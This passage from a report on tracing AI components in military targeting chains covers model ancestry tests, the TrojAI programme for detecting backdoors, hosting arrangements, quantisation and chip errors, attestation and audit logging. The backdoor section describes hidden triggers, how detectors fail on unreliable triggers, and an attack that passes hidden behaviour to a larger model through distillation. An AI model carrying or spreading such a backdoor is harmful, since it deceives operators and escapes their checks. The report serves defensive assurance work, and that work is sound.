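When a vendor withholds the weights, a buyer can only study the model's outputs. *Stemma* (2026) looks for fine-grained patterns of choices that a model passes on to models derived from it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single name. Its test used 455 models with at most 3 billion parameters (individual weights), far smaller than the most capable models on the market. These tests need the ancestor to be among the candidates, so they cannot identify one that a vendor has never released.

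### Planted flaws and the TrojAI results

Ordinary testing can miss a flaw planted in a model, because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a word or a mark painted on a vehicle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the commercial models inside military decision support systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

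IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find such flaws in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the programme's final report. Research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran them on clean and sabotaged models that the teams had not seen.

The two methods that emerged were weight analysis, which searches for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that reliably sets off bad behaviour. Weight analysis is fast but gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

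The evaluators scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random sabotaged model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. Four teams scored 1.0 on the main test for language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, scores typically dropped by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but the lower scores on it are a good reason not to rely on a perfect score.

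A less reliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose, in the invented example, that a painted mark on the lorry pushes each sighting below the pass mark half the time, independently of the others. The tracker starts a track only if all three of the sightings that would otherwise have passed still do. The painted mark hides at least one of them, and so prevents the track, seven times in eight.

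Detectors also raise false alarms, because clean models pick up misleading shortcuts that look like planted flaws. A model might learn, without any tampering, that a canvas cover means a military lorry. The distinction may matter little to a military user, since an enemy could exploit either. No method yet removes a flaw with certainty. NIST, the US standards agency, which ran the public leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the datasets used and do not measure a detector's general quality.

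A clean ancestry test doesn't rule out a planted flaw either. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which a small sabotaged model passes its hidden behaviour to a larger one through distillation, which ancestry tests cannot detect.

Reese, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that TrojAI did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters and that its researchers assumed they had the models' weights. TrojAI's methods therefore suit the drone's detector much better than the language model that writes the summary.

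### What each hosting arrangement lets the military check

How fully the military can identify a model depends mainly on who holds the weights. The military may hold them itself, use a vendor's model inside a government enclave (a closed-off part of a government network or cloud), or send requests to a service on the vendor's own computers, as the summary service does in the invented example.

| What the military wants to check | Weights it holds | Vendor's model in a government enclave | Vendor's remote service |
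|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights are on file | Yes, by computing the hash | Only if the contract gives its engineers access to the file | No; it has the vendor's word |
| System prompts and filters | All that it installed | Its own, and any the vendor discloses | Its own, and any the vendor discloses |
| Ancestry and planted flaws | With tests on weights and on outputs | With tests on outputs, unless it has access to the weights | With tests on outputs only |
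| Whether the model has changed | Yes | Yes, if updates need its approval | Only if the vendor gives notice or the answers visibly change |
| How an old request would run today | Yes, if it kept the files and settings | If the contract preserves old versions | If the vendor still offers that version |

Moving a service into an enclave protects the data, but it does little to establish which model produced an output unless the contract also covers access and updates. For example, the three model families on GenAI.mil (ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini) have all cleared Impact Level 5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Impact Level 5 is the highest Pentagon authorisation for computing environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. It concerns where data may go, and a model could change without affecting it.

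OpenAI's terms give it control over important information about which model produced an output. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its models will run only in the cloud and not "at the edge" (on equipment in the field, such as a drone). It will also control its own safety software and keep security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. If that software blocks or alters an answer, the military's trace record needs to include this, and only OpenAI can supply the information.

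Another gap arises if people paste text from the portal's chat window into a briefing by hand, because nothing links the briefing to a model unless they note which one they used. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once.

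### A layer that the state controls

The Pentagon now wants several models so that it can switch between them. Emil Michael, its chief technology official, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute that led to Claude's removal. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. If analysts switch between models, the trace record has to include the model used for each request, because an output attributed only to "Maven" could have come from any of them.

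*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes placing state-owned software between users and the vendors' models. The software chooses which model gets each request, converts the answers to a common format, applies the military's own rules, and sends important cases to a person for approval. It logs the model and version behind each output, along with the prompts, rules triggered and human interventions. Because the rest of the system receives answers only in the common format, the military can replace a model without rebuilding the rest of the system, and can return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

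The main argument is that a vendor can shape military decisions without giving orders, by building refusals into a model, updating the model at an awkward time, or threatening to withdraw it.

The argument for the log is convincing, but the design is untested. With a remote service, the layer can record only the version name the vendor reports. A common format makes it easier to swap models than to compare them, so each replacement still needs testing on stored requests. The layer also adds its own routing rules and settings to the delegation chain, and these need trace records too.

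Access to several models doesn't automatically provide independent checks either. The Air Force Personnel Center suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", but in the invented example, three models given the same six-year-old depot entry would probably all agree that the lorry had stopped at a depot.

### The vendors' case for withholding details

Vendors have reasons to withhold parts of a model's identity. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, notes that training data can include patient records or customer behaviour, and that a model's design may be valuable intellectual property. A buyer of a closed model may therefore get only the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. OpenAI also argues, on safety grounds, that controlling deployment makes its limits on military use easier to enforce. A vendor that handed over the weights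 would lose much of that control, and each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal them.

These are good reasons to withhold the weights and the training data, but they don't justify withholding hashes. A hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about how the model works. The vendor could supply one with every answer, along with hashes of its system prompt and filter settings. Someone might guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, but the vendor can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the prompt before hashing it. The military would still be trusting the vendor to report the right hashes, but after a disputed strike an inspector could ask for the files and check them against those hashes.

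An independent laboratory could go further by examining the weights without giving the military a copy. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped for a laboratory that would assess AI models before the government bought them, much as the American company Underwriters Laboratories tests products for safety. It could check a model's hash and ancestry and search for planted flaws, but for frontier models it would first need better detectors than TrojAI produced.

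## Checking what the chip and its software did

The approved detector can pass every hash check on the drone and still score the lorry differently than it did in testing. The hash identifies the model file, but other software then converts that file for the accelerator, and the accelerator may do its arithmetic differently or wrongly. Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, argues that the model running on the device is therefore not the one a program office reviews, and that engineers rarely track the conversion as carefully as the model itself. The white paper comes from Latent AI, which sells tools for this conversion, but measurements by other researchers support the claim.

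### From the tested model to the one that flies

Engineers usually train a detector on large graphics processors (GPUs) using 32-bit numbers. To put it on a drone, they export it to a portable file and compile that file into instructions for one kind of chip. They usually also quantise it, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware. On the drone, a driver lets other programs use the chip, and the chip runs built-in software called firmware.

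| Step | What can change | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An operation gives different results in the new format | Outputs of both versions on the same frames |
| Compilation | The order of additions and the number format | Compiler version and log, hash of the compiled file |
| Quantisation | The rounding of weights and intermediate results | Bits and ranges used in each layer, images used to choose the ranges |
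| Driver | Which routines do the arithmetic | Driver version on the drone that day |
| Firmware | Clock speed and the handling of errors | Firmware version and hash, preferably signed by the chip |
| Chip | Correctness of the arithmetic, through a defect or wear | Serial number, hours of use, date and result of the last test |

Exporting a model can change its results without producing an error message. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes running several detectors on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones. One model lost 3.24 percentage points of accuracy at 16-bit precision, while the others lost less than 0.4. The researchers traced the loss to one operation that ran normally but gave different results from the original, and they had not fixed it when they published.

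Some compilers time several routines for each operation and keep the fastest, so two builds from the same file can differ. The unit should store the compiled file, because a later rebuild may not reproduce it. A compiler may also ignore a setting. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), a request for 4-bit code on a newer Jetson silently produced 16-bit code. This did not reduce accuracy, but a trace record copied from the build settings would have been false. The record should list the format the compiler actually used in each layer.

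### How rounding moves a score across the pass mark

Eight bits can represent 256 values. If an engineer spreads them evenly from −8 to 8, the gap between neighbouring values, called the step, is 16/255, or about 0.063. Rounding to the nearest value can change a number by up to half a step, about 0.031.

A detector typically computes a raw number *x* for each box, then converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

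score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

In the invented example, an *x* of 1.399 gives a score of 0.802. If rounding lowers *x* by half a step to 1.368, the score drops to 0.797 and the box falls below the pass mark of 0.80.

The lorry's sighting at 0.81 could survive that, but a drop of just over one step would remove it, leaving two boxes and no track. A rise of just under one step would have admitted the rejected sighting at 0.79. Shifts of this size are plausible because every layer of the network rounds its results and passes the rounding errors to the next layer.

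The range of values matters as much as the number of bits. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a detector for measuring cucumbers. Its last layer put box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 in the same table. Quantisation rounded every value in the table to a multiple of a single step, and the coordinates' wide range made that step 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 is about a ninth of the step, so it rounded to zero, and the detector found nothing in any image. It was also the fastest detector the researchers measured on the same computer, so a buyer comparing speeds would have ranked it first. Leaving the last layer unquantised fixed the fault.

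An 8-bit waste detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) failed in a similar way. It output box coordinates, but all its class scores were zero, and the researchers did not establish why. On a drone, a detector with this fault would report no objects, just as a working detector would over an empty road.

Milder losses are harder to notice. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) quantised a ship detector for a chip intended for satellites. On a test set of about 1,600 vessels, the quantised version missed 394, up from 267 at the same confidence threshold of 0.30, while false alarms fell from 236 to 198. Three quarters of the vessels that both versions found scored lower after quantisation. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of the missed vessels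 but caused more false alarms.

Tests of the 32-bit model don't establish how a pass mark will perform on the compressed model that the drone runs. If the detector's supplier chose 0.80 before compressing the model, it should repeat the tests on the compiled build and record those results beside the pass mark.

A standard correction for quantisation wouldn't work. *CrowdCC* (2026) measured how much accuracy crowd-counting models lose when images are degraded, and how quantisation changes that loss. In 104 comparisons, the median change was 0.04 percentage points at 16 bits and 1.91 at 8 bits. The 8-bit version lost less accuracy from image degradation in 60 cases and more in 44. A detector that loses little accuracy from quantisation on clear footage may therefore still lose more in haze, and only a test on hazy footage would show this.

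### The same model on different chips

Two drones running the same 8-bit model file can label the same image differently if their chips differ. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one image classifier on several embedded and desktop processors with identical weights and rounding ranges. At 32 bits, every pair of devices that Shin compared agreed on the labels of all 1,000 images. At 8 bits, pairs that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000, while the other pairs agreed on 958 to 965.

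The routines add whole numbers exactly, so the difference arises afterwards, when each routine rescales and rounds the total in its own way. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the label changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced. A test report with one accuracy figure per chip would therefore show no difference, although about one image in 25 got a different label.

Some accelerators also require their own quantisation. When Shin gave a Qualcomm accelerator a model quantised elsewhere, the accelerator ignored the supplied ranges, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without any reported error. A DEEPX chip rejected the same kind of model, which is much safer. Shin had only one unit of each device, so the results don't show how much chips of the same type vary.

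When a computer adds fractional numbers, it rounds the results, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and must add 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and after the second 4 the total is still 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a neural network adds up millions of numbers and chips split that work in different ways, so their totals can still differ.

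Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how far such differences can spread. In 2025 the company sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the model always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

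The cause was other users' requests, which the server processes in the same batch. The number of requests in a batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. With routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without it.

In the invented chain, this affects the summary service. The service shares a supplier's server with other customers, so its summaries can vary even at temperature zero. If an investigator reruns the request and gets different text, that does not show that anyone altered the record. The drone's detector is less affected because it has the accelerator to itself and can process a fixed number of frames at a time.

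### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was guarding the nearby air base but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US audit office GAO, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew with every hour the battery was running.

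The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count to seconds, and its registers, which held numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly off. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second per tick, which adds up to 0.34 seconds over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

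The computer used this time to place the range gate, the patch of sky where the radar looked for the missile. As the error grew, the gate moved away from the missile.

| Hours switched on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours, the target was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100.

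The designers had expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft over Europe. In the Gulf, the Army left batteries in fixed positions to defend against much faster missiles.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the system would lose a target. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they didn't calculate the 20-hour limit because they assumed nobody ran a battery that long. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

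Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crews only needed to know to do this every few hours.

Better records would also have helped. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the U.S. Army learned of the shift from their data. For a modern drone, the equivalent precautions are to include the hours since the last restart in each trace record and to test the software for longer than any planned mission.

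### Chips that miscalculate without warning

The Patriot's computer ran its program as written. A faulty chip may instead return a wrong answer to a correct instruction and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem at Facebook, where the processors' own error reporting missed such faults and tracing one could take months. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google.

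The problem is now more common in accelerators. Meta (2025) reports it in about one device in a thousand and attributes this to denser chips. Whether a fault appears depends on the data being processed and the device's voltage, temperature and age. Some devices fail only after months of use.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from data centres run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Synthetic tests, which run standard calculations, had missed more than 60% of the company's faulty devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year afterwards. Clock speeds, temperatures and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs, so the only way to find a fault was to check the output.

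The errors also depended on the type of calculation. Of the four GPUs examined more closely, two made errors with 8-bit whole numbers but none with 16-bit fractions. Both would have passed a self-test that used only 16-bit arithmetic, and could then have made errors when running an 8-bit detector.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and caught 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. The vendor's own diagnostic tests caught two of eight machines with known faults, but all eight had passed similar tests before entering service, so their faults were harder than usual to detect. On another GPU, a known memory fault stopped showing up in any test after a restart, then came back a month later. Restarting would have saved the Patriot battery, but here it only hid the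 fault, so a maintainer should log test results before and after a restart.

Error-correcting memory detects bits that change while in storage, but it does not detect wrong arithmetic and stores the wrong result as usual. Lei and colleagues also found one changed bit in memory that the protection should have detected but did not. In the simulated GPU faults of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so testing a detector by flipping one bit at a time would miss the more common kind.

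These counts and the Thinking Machines result all come from data centres and may not apply to drones. At the rate Lei and colleagues found, a fleet of 1,000 drones flying 500 hours a year each would have about one incident every four years. The true rate could be lower, because a drone's accelerator is smaller and spends less time at full load, or higher, because heat, cold and unsteady power are harder to control in the field. The measurements by Shin, by Goudemant and colleagues, and on the Jetsons are better evidence about drones because they used embedded hardware, but they concern conversion and rounding rather than faulty chips.

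One silent error in two million hours hardly matters to most users, but military users have to consider it because an investigator may be asked, years later, to rule out such an error for a particular frame.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about the hardware, firmware and software it is running. RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, defines the roles involved. On the drone, the process would go as follows.

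1. The manufacturer builds a secret key and a small piece of unchangeable code into the chip. This is the root of trust, which everyone else has to take on faith.
2. When the drone starts, that code computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the one after, and so on through firmware, driver and detector. Each hash is a measurement, and the chip keeps them where later software can't rewrite them.
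3. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the drone a random number. The chip signs the measurements together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares each measurement with a list of approved values.
5. The unit reads the verifier's result and decides whether the drone may fly.

Remote attestation was well established for data-centre GPUs by 2026. Nvidia has offered it since its H100 generation, in which each GPU has its own key and can sign a report on its firmware and settings. That report doesn't identify the model, so the server's main processor has to measure the program and the weights and report the results. The verifier must then check both reports and confirm that they come from the same machine.

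Smaller field modules more often have secure boot, in which the device refuses to start software without an approved signature. This helps protect the device but gives outsiders no evidence of what it ran. A buyer should ask whether the module can also sign a report, and whether that report covers the accelerator's firmware as well as the main processor's.

A valid report shows what the device loaded, not that it calculated correctly. A GPU with a worn-out arithmetic unit can run approved firmware and sign a valid report. Because the measurements are taken at loading, they may miss later changes in memory. They also cover only the files someone chose to include. If the pass mark is in a configuration file that was left out, anyone able to edit that file could change the pass mark to 0.82 without changing the report. Someone with physical possession of a device may also be able to extract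 its keys or falsify its measurements.

Step 3 needs a connection, which a drone may not have in flight. Using the radio can also be dangerous. Tzoumas quotes Chris Ritter of the computer maker Dell, who says that under electronic warfare "the transmission itself becomes a location". It is safer to attest on the ground before take-off and again after landing. RFC 9334 also allows a device to carry the verifier's signed result, like a passport, and show it to other systems later.

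An offline verifier needs its own copy of the approved values and the list of withdrawn keys. If that copy is a month old, the verifier may accept firmware that the manufacturer withdrew last week, or reject a legitimate update. The trace record should therefore include both the verifier's verdict and the date of the copy it used. The passport also needs an expiry time, and the drone needs a clock that nobody can set back without being detected.

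### Where the chip came from

In 2012 a Senate Armed Services Committee investigation reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeiting in the US defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many were old chips that sellers had salvaged from scrap and marked as new.

Pentagon contracting rules now require suppliers to buy electronic parts from the original maker or its authorised dealers where they can, and to inspect and test parts from anyone else. The Pentagon also accredits trusted suppliers for chips made specially for it. This accreditation helps little with accelerators, because most are commercial products from ordinary factories. The military therefore relies largely on the chip maker's own controls.

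Attestation can expose some fakes, because a copied chip has no key with a genuine certificate. A used chip sold as new would pass, because its key is genuine. The used chip may also be closer to failure, if the ageing that Zheng and colleagues found in data centres happens in smaller chips too. A buyer can look for used chips by comparing serial numbers with the maker's sales records and examining a sample of each batch for signs of earlier use, such as re-marked surfaces.

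Factories substitute parts and workshops swap boards, so a hardware bill of materials is useful only if it describes the individual drone and not just the model line. The manufacturer should supply a parts list for each drone, including serial and batch numbers, and the workshop should update it with every repair. If each trace record then includes the accelerator's serial number, a maintainer who learns of a bad batch of accelerators can find the nominations that depended on them.

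Buying from two chip makers reduces dependence on either, but it makes comparison harder. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), from Meta, reports that the training losses of models trained on Nvidia and AMD chips were within 0.3% of each other. That figure is an average over very large data-centre runs, and Shin's results show that averages can be equal even when the answers for individual images differ.

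### The checks to run

Three checks together cover most of these faults.

| Fault | Reference frames at start-up | Comparison with a second device | Error counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken export or wrong build | Catches it | Catches it only if the second device has the right build | Usually miss it |
| Constant arithmetic fault | Catches it if the frames trigger it | Catches it | Usually miss it |
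| Occasional arithmetic fault | Usually misses it | Catches it only on the frames compared | Usually miss it |
| Failing memory | May catch it | May catch it | Usually catch it |
| Error that grows with running time | Misses it | Misses it if both have run equally long | Catch it if they include hours since restart |

For the first check, engineers store a set of frames on the drone, along with the scores that the approved build gave on a healthy chip of the same type. At every start-up, the detector processes the frames and a program compares its scores with the stored ones. The set should include an empty road, poor weather and several vehicles that score close to 0.80. The test has to use the compiled build that will fly, because two of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined would have passed the test in another number format.

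The same build on the same type of chip should usually give identical scores, so the program can treat any difference as a failure. If the driver makes exact repetition impossible, engineers need to measure the normal variation and set the tolerance just above it. A loose tolerance could let through a change of 0.005, which is enough to lose a sighting.

A short test will probably miss a rare fault. If a chip gets one frame in 1,000 wrong, a test with 100 reference frames has about a 10% chance of catching the fault, and a test needs about 3,000 frames for a 95% chance. An accelerator that processes 30 frames a second would finish 3,000 in 100 seconds, which is feasible before take-off. Some of the faults in the ByteDance study appeared in fewer than one run in a million, which is too rare for a start-up test to catch. Repeating the test after landing, while the chip is still hot, also helps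 because some faults depend on temperature.

After landing, a ground computer with the same type of accelerator and the same build checks the drone's results by rerunning every frame behind a nomination, along with any sighting that scored within about 0.01 of the pass mark. In the invented example, it would rerun all six sightings of the lorry because they led to a nomination. A different type of chip is a poor choice because Shin's healthy devices disagreed on about 4% of images. If the decision can't wait for the landing, the drone can process a frame twice on its own accelerator. That may expose an occasional fault, but a constant one would give the same wrong answer both times.

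Finally, the drone should log corrected and uncorrected memory errors, driver resets, temperature, clock speed, hours since restart and the time taken per frame with each batch of detections. These readings take up almost no storage. Frame times can reveal a faulty chip, as one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs took 50 times as long as normal on some calculations. Counters that show no errors are weak evidence that the arithmetic was right, since Zheng and colleagues found no link between memory-error counts and silent corruption.

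When a drone fails any of these checks, every nomination since its last successful test is in doubt. Meta's slowest method tests each machine every 45 to 60 days, which on a drone could mean reviewing two months of nominations. If the drone were tested at every start-up and after every landing, the unit would normally have to recheck only one mission, and could do so if it had kept the frames.

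## Recording decisions while the system runs

Nobody can rerun a frame or look up a chip's error counts after a flight unless the system stored them during the flight. The log therefore needs to be designed before the first mission, including which fields each record has, how to link records from different suppliers, and who can read, change or delete them.

### The Army prototype without an activity log

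On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, signed a memo about the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. Chiulli, whose job included authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army "cannot see what users are doing", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Anduril had won a $100 million contract for the prototype a few months earlier, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

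Any authorised user of the early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted applications from other companies whose security the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws still awaiting assessment. Chiulli judged that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access, and wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk". Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, also quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

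The gaps made one another worse, because a log may be the only way to discover misuse when everyone can open everything. A malicious application could have copied classified files without leaving any sign.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint about access and logging, which are matters of design. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, reported on 2 October that the Army had fixed the problems. A day later, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the Army had fixed many issues within days or weeks but that one application probably still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir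 battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Anduril's reply implies that the missing log had been fixed, but none of the published replies describes a new log.

The Army has since expanded the system. In June 2026 it chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer and kept Palantir as a partner (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). About 10,000 soldiers took part in a test in the Mojave Desert in July. Hardware overheated and connections failed fairly often, and the division's commander called the system "ready, but not done" (DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* gives the fullest account). The next step is to extend the data layer to I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Ceder reported that the nine companies the Army hired in October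 to write applications will share $93.6 million.

In response to Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications, Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. The complaint about logging has not been publicly answered. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examines the programme's schedule and cost, including a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but does not discuss the memo. A reviewer with access could check the logging in minutes by asking for a list of everything one named user opened the day before.

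### The fields of a trace record

A log of user actions would cover only the last part of the invented chain, so the automated parts need records too. The table shows a record for the lorry's third sighting, which scored 0.79 and went no further.

| Field | Entry (invented example) | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | Drone 12, flight 88, record 412,215 | Notice gaps in the sequence |
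| Trace identifier | 0af7…319c | Find other suppliers' records of the same frame |
| Time | 14:03:07.5 by the drone's clock | Place the event among others |
| Clock state | Set 3 hours 58 minutes earlier, error at most 0.3 seconds | Judge how far to trust the time |
| Input | Frame 412,215, hash 9e07… | Identify the exact picture |
| What acted on it | Detector, identity hash c41b…; accelerator 5530, firmware 2.4 | Look up the weights, settings and chip |
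| Output | One box, "military truck", score 0.79 | See what the detector found |
| Outcome | Not passed on; pass mark 0.80 | See why the tracker never received it |
| Authority | Release order 17 | Find who approved this detector for use |
| State of the device | 4 hours since restart, no memory errors, 71°C | Look for signs of a hardware fault |
| Handling label | Classification and permitted recipients | Decide who may see the record |
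| Previous record's hash | 51d3… | Detect changes to the log |
| This record's hash | e8a6… | Detect changes to the log |

With several boxes in the frame, a record like this might reach 2 kilobytes (kB).

Records of other hand-offs need different contents. The summary service should store the full request along with the answer. The analyst's record should include what was on the screen, when it appeared and what the analyst chose, even if they rejected the target. A single authority field is enough for a fixed chain like this one, but not when software agents pass tasks to one another.

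### One identifier across many suppliers

Each supplier will number its records in its own way. The W3C, which also published PROV, solved the same problem for web services with a standard header that travels with each request. W3C's *Trace Context* gives this example:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first two digits are the version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which every service handling the request copies unchanged. The next 16 identify the sender's own step, and each service replaces them before passing the request on, as http.dev explains. The last two digits hold settings.

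Suppose different companies supply the matching software and the summary service, and each keeps its own log. An investigator can find both records by searching the logs for the same 32 characters, and the step identifiers show which program called the other.

The header was designed for a single request that sets off others, but the drone's chain also merges inputs. The tracker combines three frames, each with its own trace identifier, into one track, so it should give the track a new identifier and list the three old ones in the track's record. A radio message from the drone also needs its own field for the identifier, because the header is made for web traffic. If an analyst retypes a grid reference into another program without copying the identifier, the link to the trace is lost.

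Most ordinary tracing tools also keep only a fraction of traces, to limit overhead, according to the monitoring company Dynatrace. A sample is enough to find out why a website is slow, but not enough for an inquiry. If the drone kept the records of one frame in ten, chosen at random, it would have all three of the lorry's accepted sightings only once in 1,000 cases. The contract should rule out sampling for trace records.

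Suppliers also need to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the contents of such records, including calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends a name for each call that combines the operation with the requested model. If a router then picks another model, the record also needs the name of the model that answered. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that these conventions are still in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. A buyer can still adopt them but should specify the version in the contract, because suppliers following different versions may use different field names.

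### Clocks and the order of events

A shared identifier links the records, but putting them in order usually depends on their timestamps. A cheap quartz clock can easily be wrong by 20 parts per million, which over an eight-hour flight adds up to 0.6 seconds, long enough for the camera to record 17 frames. If the drone's clock is fast by that much, the records may show the ground software matching the lorry to the depot before the detector had detected the lorry.

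An investigator would spot that mistake, because an effect can't come before its cause. Clock errors are more dangerous when neither event caused the other. Suppose a clerk marks the depot entry as disputed at 14:05:00 and the analyst opens it at 14:05:20, each by their own computer's clock. The analyst seems to have ignored a warning. But if the analyst's clock was 30 seconds fast and the clerk's was right, the analyst opened the entry at 14:04:50, ten seconds before the clerk marked it.

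The usual remedy is to set all the clocks from one source. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, requires this of US civilian agencies and recommends time from the Naval Observatory or the standards agency NIST. The memo exempts national security systems, so a military buyer would have to copy the requirement into its own contract. Drones often get the time from GPS, which an enemy can jam, so the trace record includes the time since the clock was last set.

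If one clock may be wrong by *a* seconds and the other by *b*, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than *a* + *b*. Connected events can be ordered without clocks by a method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1978. Each part keeps a counter and sends its value with every message. On receiving a message, a part sets its own counter to

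max(own counter, received counter) + 1

so a cause always has a lower number than its effect. This would put the detection before the match, but it could not settle whether the analyst saw the warning, because no message passed between the clerk and the analyst.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A record in the right order is still only a file that someone might edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including each record's predecessor in its hash:

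h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. If someone later changes the lorry's 0.79 to 0.81, the hash of record 412,215 no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the 451,785 records that follow it on the flight.

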